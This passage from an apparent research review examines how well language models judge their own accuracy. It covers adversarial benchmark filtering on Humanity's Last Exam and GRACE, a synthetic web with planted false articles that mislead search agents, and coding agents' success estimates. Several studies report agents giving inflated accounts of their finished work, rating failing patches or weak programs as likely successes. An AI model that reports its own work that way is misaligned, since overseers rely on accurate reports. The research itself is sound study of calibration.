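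The study's title is stronger than its evidence for two further reasons. First, Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean what this report calls discrimination, so their results don't show whether the models are calibrated in the usual sense. Second, they used yes/no answers, which don't record degrees of confidence. A model that is 60% sure of one answer and 95% sure of another will probably say yes to both, so its responses won't show any private knowledge behind the difference. They had a good reason for this choice, since different companies' models use percentage scales differently, but it makes a failure to find self-knowledge less conclusive.

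Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Given only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results. When the answers were included, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

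However, prediction accuracy is a crude measure here. Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, but it got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

### Evidence for model-specific knowledge

Different models often get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, which can hide a model's self-knowledge as well as create the appearance of it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues examined this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity as it finished reading a question, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from this activity whether the model would answer correctly. They also trained probes to make the same prediction from another model's activity.

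On the full question sets, a probe on another model usually predicted a model's success about as well as a probe on the model itself. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs that one would succeed were also good signs for the other. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own activity was the better predictor in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but it gave no advantage in mathematics.

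The advantage was modest. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the gains were between .015 and .034 AUROC on two of the three factual sets and less consistent on the third. The choice of questions also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because on this subset any sign that it will succeed is a sign that the model under test will fail. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much a model's own activity would help on an ordinary sample, where they found little or no benefit. Still, they selected the mathematics problems in the same way and found no gain, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the factual result. The most likely explanation is that these models carry some information about whether they can recall a particular fact, though Moran and Whiting's results suggest that they mostly don't report it when asked.

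Confidence stated after an attempt looks more promising. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine benchmarks. They measured each task's difficulty by how many of the other three models solved it, and compared right and wrong attempts only at the same level of difficulty. This comparison lowered the average AUROC of stated confidence only from .765 to .736. The drop was much larger on olympiad problems, from .845 to .746, but there was none on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

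This doesn't contradict Moran and Whiting, whose models never rated an answer they had just given. After an attempt, a model can detect a gap in its proof or a program that doesn't run. It is unclear how much of the remaining .736 reflects self-knowledge. Counting how many of the three other models solved a task gives only four levels of difficulty, and tasks that all three solved can still differ a lot. The comparison also did not test whether a different model could have found the same mistakes in the finished work.

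Zhang and colleagues also estimated confidence from a record of how often a model had succeeded on similar tasks when it was similarly confident. Replacing this with another model's record lowered AUROC by .03 to .06 on five of six datasets. Models therefore fail in partly different ways, which leaves room for self-knowledge. But here the information about each model came from its graded results, as it did for the teacher in the earlier example.

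Models may have more self-knowledge about their behaviour than about their accuracy. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. A model can have this kind of self-knowledge without being able to tell whether its answers are right.

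### What a test has to hold constant

Confidence is evidence of self-knowledge only if it predicts a model's success better than task difficulty does. Researchers need to compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to equally hard tasks, and to estimate difficulty from enough other models that the tasks in each difficulty level are about equally hard. When they compare two models, they also need to match them on overall accuracy, or a difference in general ability can be mistaken for self-knowledge about particular questions.

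Researchers should compare a model's judgments of itself with those of another model that has the same information. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model with special access to its own state should judge that state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. If the first model has seen its finished answer and working, the second should see them too. The second model should also be about as capable as the first and have learned from the same past results, since Qwen's greater knowledge made it a better judge of Llama's answers than Llama was.

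Finally, the model must not be able to see the outcome. In WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing AI agents, the transcript often includes the score, so a model can copy the result instead of predicting it. Zhang and colleagues therefore left WebShop out of their main comparison. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of .951 on WebShop, the highest for any agent task they examined.

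## AI calibration on selected, adversarial and synthetic questions

Adversarial filtering is common because benchmark builders want questions that the newest models cannot answer. It can make a calibrated model look overconfident, and the size of this effect depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes and how many of them it shares with other models.

### What filtering does to a calibrated model

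Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 500 and gets 450 right, and gives 60% confidence on the other 500 and gets 300 right. A benchmark builder then keeps only the 250 questions the model got wrong.

| Confidence | Questions | Wrong, so kept | Right on a second attempt, if errors are pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 60% | 500 | 200 | 120 |
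| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 165 |

Mean confidence on the kept questions is (50 · 90% + 200 · 60%) / 250 = 66%. If the model gives the same answers again, its accuracy is zero and it is 66 percentage points overconfident.

But the model may not repeat its mistakes. If its errors are random, it has a 90% chance of being right every time it tries a question from the first group, including the ones it got wrong before. On a second attempt it should get 165 of the 250 right, or 66%. This matches its mean confidence, so it is calibrated again.

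Real models fall in between. Suppose the 60% group is an even mix of two kinds of question that the model can't tell apart. It gets the easier kind right 90% of the time and the harder kind 30% of the time. Removing the questions it gets right on one attempt leaves about 200, of which 175 are the harder kind. On a second attempt, the model gets 37.5% of the 200 right, so it is 22.5 points overconfident.

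The same reasoning works when other models do the filtering. Among questions with the same confidence, write q for the tested model's chance of getting a question right, and r for the chance that at least one filter model gets it right. If the tested model was calibrated before the filtering, then on the questions that survive

overconfidence = cov(q, r) / (1 − mean of r)

When a model filters its own questions, q and r are equal and the covariance is the variance of q, which is 0.09 in the last example. Dividing by 0.4 gives the 22.5 points. If the filter models' mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's, the covariance is zero and the filter does not distort measured calibration. The covariance can also be negative, and then a calibrated model looks underconfident because the filter kept questions that the tested model is unusually good at.

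Models repeat many of their mistakes. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models ten attempts at the ordinary version of each of 60 graduate economics problems. The models were right 60% of the time on the problems they also rated for difficulty. In 20.4% of model-problem pairs, the model was wrong all ten times, and these pairs account for about half of all the wrong answers. The tests used a setting that makes output as repeatable as possible, so mistakes may persist less in normal use. Ashuach and colleagues found that different models also often fail on the same questions.

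### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that they tested each question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives a looser rule for multiple-choice questions, which were accepted if the models did no better than chance. Contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, of which 13,000 passed this filter and went on to human reviewers.

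The exam's calibration error is a relative of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₘ/N) · (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² )

Phan and colleagues reported calibration errors above 70% for every model in their paper. Scale Labs reports that the first results showed calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. According to Texas A&M (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8%. These low scores suggest that leading models of the time rarely answered correctly when they retried questions they had already failed, or when they tried questions that other leading models had failed.

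Scale Labs calls these calibration errors strong evidence that models hallucinate, or make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence has no calibration error. If its answers were all correct at the same 0% confidence, its calibration error would be the largest possible.

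By a rough calculation, the filter could in principle explain nearly all of the original gap. Suppose a model has 85% confidence and 5% accuracy, close to the first results, and would do equally well on all 13,000 questions that passed the filter. It would get 650 of them right. If it had also answered all 57,000 rejected questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole pool would be 82%. At 85% confidence throughout, it would be only 3 points overconfident.

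Perfect accuracy on the rejected questions is implausible, though, because a question could be rejected when only one of several models answered it correctly. If the model got 70% of them right, its accuracy on the whole pool would be 58% and it would be 27 points overconfident. The filter would then account for 53 of the 80 points. The 70% is hypothetical, and the model would probably have been more confident on the rejected questions because they were easier, in which case the filter would explain less of the overconfidence.

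The other 27 points would not measure the model's overconfidence in general either, because even the unfiltered submissions were a selected sample. Contributors were competing for $500,000 in prizes, and the rules rewarded questions that models fail. Still, testing models on a random sample of all 70,000 submissions would replace the invented 70% with a measured figure.

Some of the gap may also come from wrong answer keys, since a model gets no credit for a correct answer that doesn't match the key. Filtering out questions that models answer correctly makes this problem worse. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the filter models answer 80% of the other 970 correctly. The filter keeps the 194 they miss, along with practically all of the 30, because even correct answers to those are marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%, and human reviewers then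 have to find them.

The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong, according to the exam's encyclopedia entry. The exam's builders partly replicated this finding. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, concludes that flawed questions bias both accuracy and calibration. But wrong answers in the key can lower a model's measured accuracy by no more than their share of the questions, so they can't explain most of an 80-point gap.

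### Later models and models unlike the filters

Calibration error on the exam has fallen since 2025, but the scores provide little evidence that models have become more cautious. Mean confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus RMS calibration error. The table uses published figures to calculate this upper limit for models named in the *Humanity's Last Exam* entry.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
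|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

Actual confidence may be well below these ceilings. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a higher ceiling than Llama 4 Maverick, even though its calibration error is 33 points lower. Much of the improvement in calibration error could come from models getting more questions right while staying about as confident as before.

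The builders can also undo part of this improvement by changing the questions, even if the models stay the same. In September 2026, they released a version of the exam with harder questions in place of some easy ones. Suppose they replace a tenth of the questions, and a model got all the old ones right with 95% confidence but gets all the new ones wrong with 80% confidence. Its overconfidence on the whole exam rises by 8.5 percentage points.

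If shared mistakes cause much of the gap, the gap should be smaller for models unlike those used to filter the questions. The evidence on this is mixed. Mistral Medium 3, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM 4.5 come from three developers and were all released after the exam, so they can't have served as filters, yet their calibration errors are about as large as the first ones measured. Stronger models have smaller errors, which may mean that their mistakes overlap less with the filters' or only that they answer more of the questions correctly.

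The filter is a weaker explanation for differences in calibration between models with similar accuracy. After the September update, Scale Labs listed two models that had answered the same questions, one with 46.50% accuracy and a calibration error of 20, and the other with 46.44% accuracy and an error of 51. The filter could account for this difference only if it had removed far more questions that the second model got right than questions that the first got right. More likely, the second model is worse calibrated, at least on questions this hard.

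### Questions written to fool a model

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, raises the same problem in a milder form. OpenAI collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4's answers, so the set should contain more of GPT-4's mistakes than a random sample of similar questions would. GPT-4 is therefore likely to show some overconfidence on this set even if it is calibrated on short factual questions in general. The effect should be weaker for models that make different mistakes.

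*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) selected questions for the model's high confidence as well as its wrong answers. Hired trivia writers produced 243 questions, each a series of clues that start hard and get easier. After every sentence, the writers could see GPT-3.5's answer and confidence. The model's answer had to stay wrong until at least the second-last sentence, and the instructions encouraged clues that led to confident wrong guesses. In the 1,000-question example, this would be like keeping only the 50 mistakes made with 90% confidence, which raises mean confidence on the kept questions from 66% to 90%.

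When Sung and colleagues tested six other models, ECE for stated confidence was 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for GPT-4, 0.39 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.78 for Mistral 7B. The two best, GPT-4o and GPT-4, share a developer with the filter model, GPT-3.5, so ability evidently matters more than a shared developer. An older set of adversarial trivia questions, from 2019, supports this, since GPT-4 could answer 80% of them after seeing 60% of the clues. Questions that one generation of models gets wrong may be fairly ordinary for the next.

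The researchers also held live tournaments in which 17 teams of trivia players competed against three of the models to answer first. Players and models had to decide when they were confident enough to interrupt the question with an answer. The models interrupted with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. For example, a question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly answered "Alice Walker".

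Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated than models, despite being less accurate. But the question writers chose clues that misled a model and stayed clear to people, which favoured the people. The result is good evidence that models have weaknesses people don't share. To compare their calibration in general, researchers would need questions that nobody chose for their effect on either group.

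### Adding misleading content to the same questions

The misleading questions in these benchmarks are also hard, and the benchmarks' builders chose them because they are hard. An experimenter can separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of question selection by asking the same question with and without the misleading content.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on an invented internet. GPT-5 generated four worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about laws, companies and studies that don't exist. The models answered 587 questions by searching these sites, and stated their confidence in each answer. In the standard condition, the search engine ranked articles by relevance. In the adversarial condition, the first page of results also had one false article placed at the top.

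| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy with one false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

(The two smallest models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.)

One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, but the one false article gave $8.7 million and called the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. This was typical of the results, in which stated confidence stayed high as accuracy fell. Both ECE and the Brier score got worse for all four models in the table.

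The false article must have caused the fall, because the worlds were equally synthetic in both conditions and the questions were the same. Shah and Ozgur had removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, but the removal applied to both conditions. People could still do the task with the false article present. On 50 of the questions, they were 98% accurate without it and 93% accurate with it.

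The experiment doesn't measure how overconfident these models are when they search the real web, because the experimenters chose how often to plant a false article. If one search in ten had a false article at the top, GPT-5's accuracy in these worlds would be about 60%, and if its confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence would rise by less than 5 points instead of 47. The experiment also didn't compare these results with results from real websites, so invented articles could affect calibration in some other way.

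Akimitsu made a smaller change to the economics problems by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't reason at length.

*Wrong and More Confident* asked the models, in a separate request, to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Despite its title, it did not ask how confident they were in their answers. The models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.071). It is safer to conclude only that they did not rate these versions as noticeably harder. If their confidence in their answers also stayed the same, the red herring would have made them about 12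 points more overconfident.

The red herring lowered models' accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems they had rated easiest, compared with 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because, in 42% of the hardest-rated cases, the model had never solved the original problem, so its accuracy could not fall.

### Changing only the difficulty

A model can't easily lower its confidence for difficulty that it doesn't notice. But models also adjusted their confidence too little on LifeEval, a set of synthetic questions about life expectancy, even though each question states the margin of error that makes it easier or harder. They were overconfident when the margin was narrowest and underconfident when it was widest.

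This is cleaner evidence of a hard-easy effect than most of the human studies provide. Nobody picked the questions because models had failed them, and the questions vary only in the person's age, sex and the margin. Random variation in the scores can't produce the effect either, because Michael and colleagues compared confidence with probabilities from life tables rather than with what happened to individual people.

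The average combines very different results from two types of model. Michael and colleagues compared five models sold as reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with six chat models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. They measured difficulty as one minus the best achievable probability of success.

| LifeEval, average per model | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
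| Mean true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence when questions are 10 points harder | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The last row matters most for the choice of test tasks. If a tester made the questions 20 points harder on average, the chat models would look about 15 points more overconfident and the reasoning models only about 3. Claude Haiku 3 would look almost 20 points more overconfident, because its confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Its confidence averages 80%, much like that of the imaginary model that gives 80% to everything. A calibration score on one set of questions therefore predicts scores on other sets better for some models than for others.

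Reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The two groups also differ in size and age, and some of the models may have memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong signs of memorisation in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7's overconfidence rises by just 1.8 points when questions get 10 points harder, and the judge found strong signs of memorisation in only one of its 751 answers.

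LifeEval isolates difficulty by leaving out most of the other ways real questions vary. All its questions are about one subject, none is misleading, and each states how precise the answer must be. The reasoning models' average overconfidence of about zero also depends on the mix of ages and margins the researchers chose. A user can't infer from it how far to trust the same models on questions about tax or medicine, which may give no sign of how hard they are.

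### Different kinds of question

The same study's overall figure of 9 points of overconfidence depends on its mix of question sets. On science questions and reading passages, where most models got over 90% right, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. On the reading passages, for example, o3 was right 98% of the time with a mean confidence of 76%.

On logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, the result depended on the model. GPT-4o got 36% of them right with 86% confidence, and o3 got 97% right with 82% confidence. The same puzzles made one model 50 points overconfident and the other 15 points underconfident, although their mean confidence was only 4 points apart. A set is hard or easy only for a particular model, so a tester can't correct for difficulty by labelling the questions once and using the labels for every model. (These figures are for 86 of the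 original 230 puzzles. The researchers had dropped any puzzle for which even one model's response was unusable, and the remaining ones may not be typical.)

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, with 50 of each of four kinds:

- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
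- **Mathematics** in which one rounding error leads to a wrong answer.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable facts**, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on a particular day.

One of the researchers wrote all the questions without help from a language model. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the mathematics questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. Its overall score therefore depends on the test having 50 questions of each kind, and a larger share of unknowable facts would have made it look less overconfident.

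The better models were also underconfident on the unknowable facts. Their stated confidence was 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, but they were correct far more often. Perhaps the options or the wording contained unintentional clues. A model can reasonably treat such questions as guesswork, but it will look miscalibrated if clues are present.

Two of the models that did best on ConfidenceBench also appear in the Humanity's Last Exam results. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the ConfidenceBench questions right, had an ECE of 0.07, and was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got 34% right and had a calibration error of 46 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 83% right with an ECE of 0.09 on ConfidenceBench, and 46% right with a calibration error of 50 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

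The exam's formula tends to give larger numbers than ECE, and the two tests used different prompts and answer formats, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 7 and 46 points. The choice of questions is a more plausible cause, but comparing two such different tests can't separate the effects of the questions' difficulty, their filtering and their wrong answer keys.

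## AI self-assessment on tasks that resemble real work

People increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out a job in many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Agents might assess their own work more accurately on such jobs than on quiz questions, because they can test it as they go. But a long job also offers more ways to fail, which its description may not reveal, and this might make their assessments less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can grade the work automatically by running tests on the code.

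### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models on short and long programming tasks. The short tasks were the 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench, each requiring one Python function. The researchers showed each problem to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, told them not to solve it, and asked how likely they were to solve it in a single attempt. In a separate request, they asked the models to write the function. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for problems they could solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

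The long tasks were 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which is based on real issues in open-source software. Models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each problem. They estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting their work. All ten models in this experiment were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail.

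We can't conclude from these two experiments whether long tasks make self-assessment worse, because the experiments differed in too many other ways. In the first, the researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before giving its forecast. They also warned the models that wrongly predicting success would lead to a very costly mistake. In the second, they left reasoning on for some models, took the first estimate only after the first tool call, and told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. The tasks also came from different sources and differed in difficulty.

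A comparison within one set of tasks is more informative. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified whose tasks typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies estimated its chance of success. Before the work began, the estimator could read the code but not run or change it. At three points during the work, it saw the first copy's work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code changes), either with ordinary instructions or with instructions to look for bugs first.

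| Mean estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

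(The first and sixth rows add the published overconfidence to the success rate, so they may be off by a point.)

Claude was 10 points underconfident three-quarters of the way through each task, although Kaddour and colleagues write that all their results show overconfidence. On the same tasks, it was 34 points overconfident about the finished patches. Its earlier doubts were not a sign that it had noticed its failures, because its confidence at that point barely distinguished the tasks it went on to solve from those it went on to fail (AUROC .52), and had fallen slightly further on the ones it solved.

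Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help either. For one task in a web browser's code, the estimated chance of success was 45% before the work, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that the estimator could not look up. After a review of the plausible-looking patch, the estimate was 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, AUROC was .02 to .09 higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after an ordinary review. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant.

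Looking for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by about 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. This improved its calibration only because it had been overconfident. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on bad patches than on good ones, which would be a real improvement, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in agents. It compared three ways of getting confidence from an agent, and the agent's confidence was higher than its success rate with all three. The paper attributes this to agents justifying an action once they have committed to it. Scores for whole runs are also hard to interpret, because pooling the estimates from every step mixes foresight with task difficulty and with how far the agent has got, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out. For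 example, if failed runs last longer, they also contribute more estimates.

### Feedback on selected tasks

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench problem. The model could accept or decline each contract. If it accepted, it gained $1 for a correct function or lost $1 for an incorrect one, and then learned the result.

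The researchers chose the problems so that a model could solve half of them on average. They drew from 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model calibrated on all 1,140 problems could be overconfident on this sample just because the researchers had set its success rate to 50%.

The selection of problems is a weaker explanation for overconfidence in the later estimates, because a model that has seen its failures can lower its confidence to match. Some models partly did so, but all were still overconfident at the ninth contract. Most improved only slightly at distinguishing problems they could solve from those they couldn't. This should have been easier than usual, since the selection had removed the 676 problems that some models solve and others don't.

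Several models still made more money as they went along. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, learned to accept only about half the contracts, though its stated confidence fell much less. Assuming risk aversion, the models' decisions were broadly consistent with their estimates. This suggests that stated confidence is somewhat related to an agent's actions, and that a model can act more cautiously without becoming well calibrated.

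### Harder tasks under the same prompt

Few studies change the tasks while keeping the models and the prompt the same. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, did this with two benchmarks of terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to do things such as configure a server or repair a program. They tested GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success on each task from the description alone. The researchers then ran each model 32 times on every task to get a fairly precise measure of its real chance of success on that task.

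| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Success, harder benchmark | Overconfidence, easier | Overconfidence, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 62.3% | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 31.5% | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 21.6% | 38 points | 41 points |

The models' success rates fell by 10 to 24 points on the harder benchmark, but their overconfidence rose by only 2 or 3 points, because they lowered their estimates of their own success by nearly as much. Overconfidence rose by 1 or 2 points for every 10 points of added difficulty, which is close to the figure for reasoning models on the life-expectancy questions in LifeEval and far below the 7 points for chat models. Difficulty can't explain the differences in overconfidence between models. Tmax-9B solved fewer tasks on the harder benchmark than Qwen3.5-9B did on the easier one, yet it was 14 points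 less overconfident.

Individual tasks show how a model can misjudge its own ability even if its sense of difficulty is reasonable. On a task about login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The matching estimates look like the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found on quiz questions. On another task, however, Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times.

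### Estimates of scores and working time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to estimate their score on a task instead of their chance of success. The tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65.1% and 60.5% of the tests on average. They overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and often gave themselves about 80 even when they had done much worse.

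These figures are estimates of a score, not confidence in the sense used in the other studies. They are more like the estimates of the Konstanz students, who guessed how many of their 50 answers were right. An agent that passes 80% of the tests on every program and reports 80% has judged its scores perfectly, even though it has finished none of the programs.

Newer models erred in different directions. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But Opus 5 scored 96.8% in these runs, compared with 82.0% for Sol, so it had little room to overrate itself. The shift from overrating to underrating may be due more to better work than to better self-knowledge. Opus 5 could still greatly overrate itself when it did badly. Both models gave themselves around 70%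 for their attempts to rebuild the PHP programming language, which scored 7% and 14.5%.

The same project shows how the choice of tasks can change a conclusion about self-knowledge. Before starting on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that most tasks would take them about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its runs 17.5. Opus 4.8 looked fairly accurate because its usual guess happened to be close to its average run time on this benchmark. On the tasks it finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did.

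Ofengenden and Andriushchenko then measured how steeply time forecasts rise with actual working time, on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 means the forecasts rise in proportion, and a slope of 0 means they don't rise at all. On ProgramBench, the slopes were 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. In the main study, which used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, they were between 0.89 and 1.12. That study used newer models and a different prompt, which may explain part of the difference. The mixture of tasks probably explains some of it too, since a model needs little self-knowledge to predict that an exam question will take less time than a research project.

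### What the benchmarks represent

Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, so their results are a fair guide to the benchmark as a whole. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate is about 9 points, much less than the 38-point gap between that rate and the model's estimate after doing the work. But the results may not carry over to the work that the benchmark is meant to resemble, because a random sample will tend to differ from that work in the same ways the benchmark does.

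According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the builders of SWE-bench Pro used a program to collect tasks from past changes to software projects, aiming for longer and more realistic tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified. These real changes may not be typical of what developers ask a model to do. They also come from projects where people often discussed a problem at length before anyone fixed it. In the benchmark, an agent gets a written description and must pass tests it can't see. If the description is vague, the agent can't ask for clarification, as it could with a user.

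The benchmark has also become easier for newer models. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent that gave 73% confidence and succeeded 80% of the time would be 7 points underconfident on tasks where GPT-5.2-Codex was 38 points overconfident.

SimpleDevQA, a set of questions about software development, is based more closely on real use. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) built it from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. In a sample of the conversations about software, 39.6% were requests for knowledge and 32.3% were requests for code. A benchmark made only of code changes therefore leaves out much of what these users wanted.

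But the questions in SimpleDevQA are not the users' questions. The builders took 3,000 conversations at random, collected web pages on the same topics, and had a language model write 9,000 questions and answers from this material. They then filtered them in three stages:

1. A model removed questions that lacked a single clear answer, were too simple, or had answers nobody could verify. The builders corrected wrong answers by hand. This left about 6,020 questions.
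2. Four models, including GPT-4o, tried to answer the questions. The builders labelled a question easy if all four got it right and difficult otherwise.
3. Human reviewers removed more of the flawed questions, leaving 2,789 easy and 2,740 difficult ones.

The set is therefore synthetic, though its topics come from real conversations, and its difficult half is a selected sample. The main accuracy results use only that half, on which GPT-4o scored 61.9%. GPT-4o had answered every easy question correctly during the filtering. If it did so again, its accuracy on the full set would be about 81%. If its average confidence were also the same on the difficult half as on the full set, its measured overconfidence would be about 19 percentage points higher on the difficult half.

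When the SimpleDevQA researchers asked models to state their confidence after answering, accuracy rose with confidence, but all the models were overconfident. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, describes its models as well calibrated, with over 90% of their high-confidence answers correct. The two studies used different models, prompts and levels of difficulty, and SimpleDevQA is also a set of short factual questions, so the results don't show that models judge themselves worse on developers' questions than on exams.

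### Grading errors

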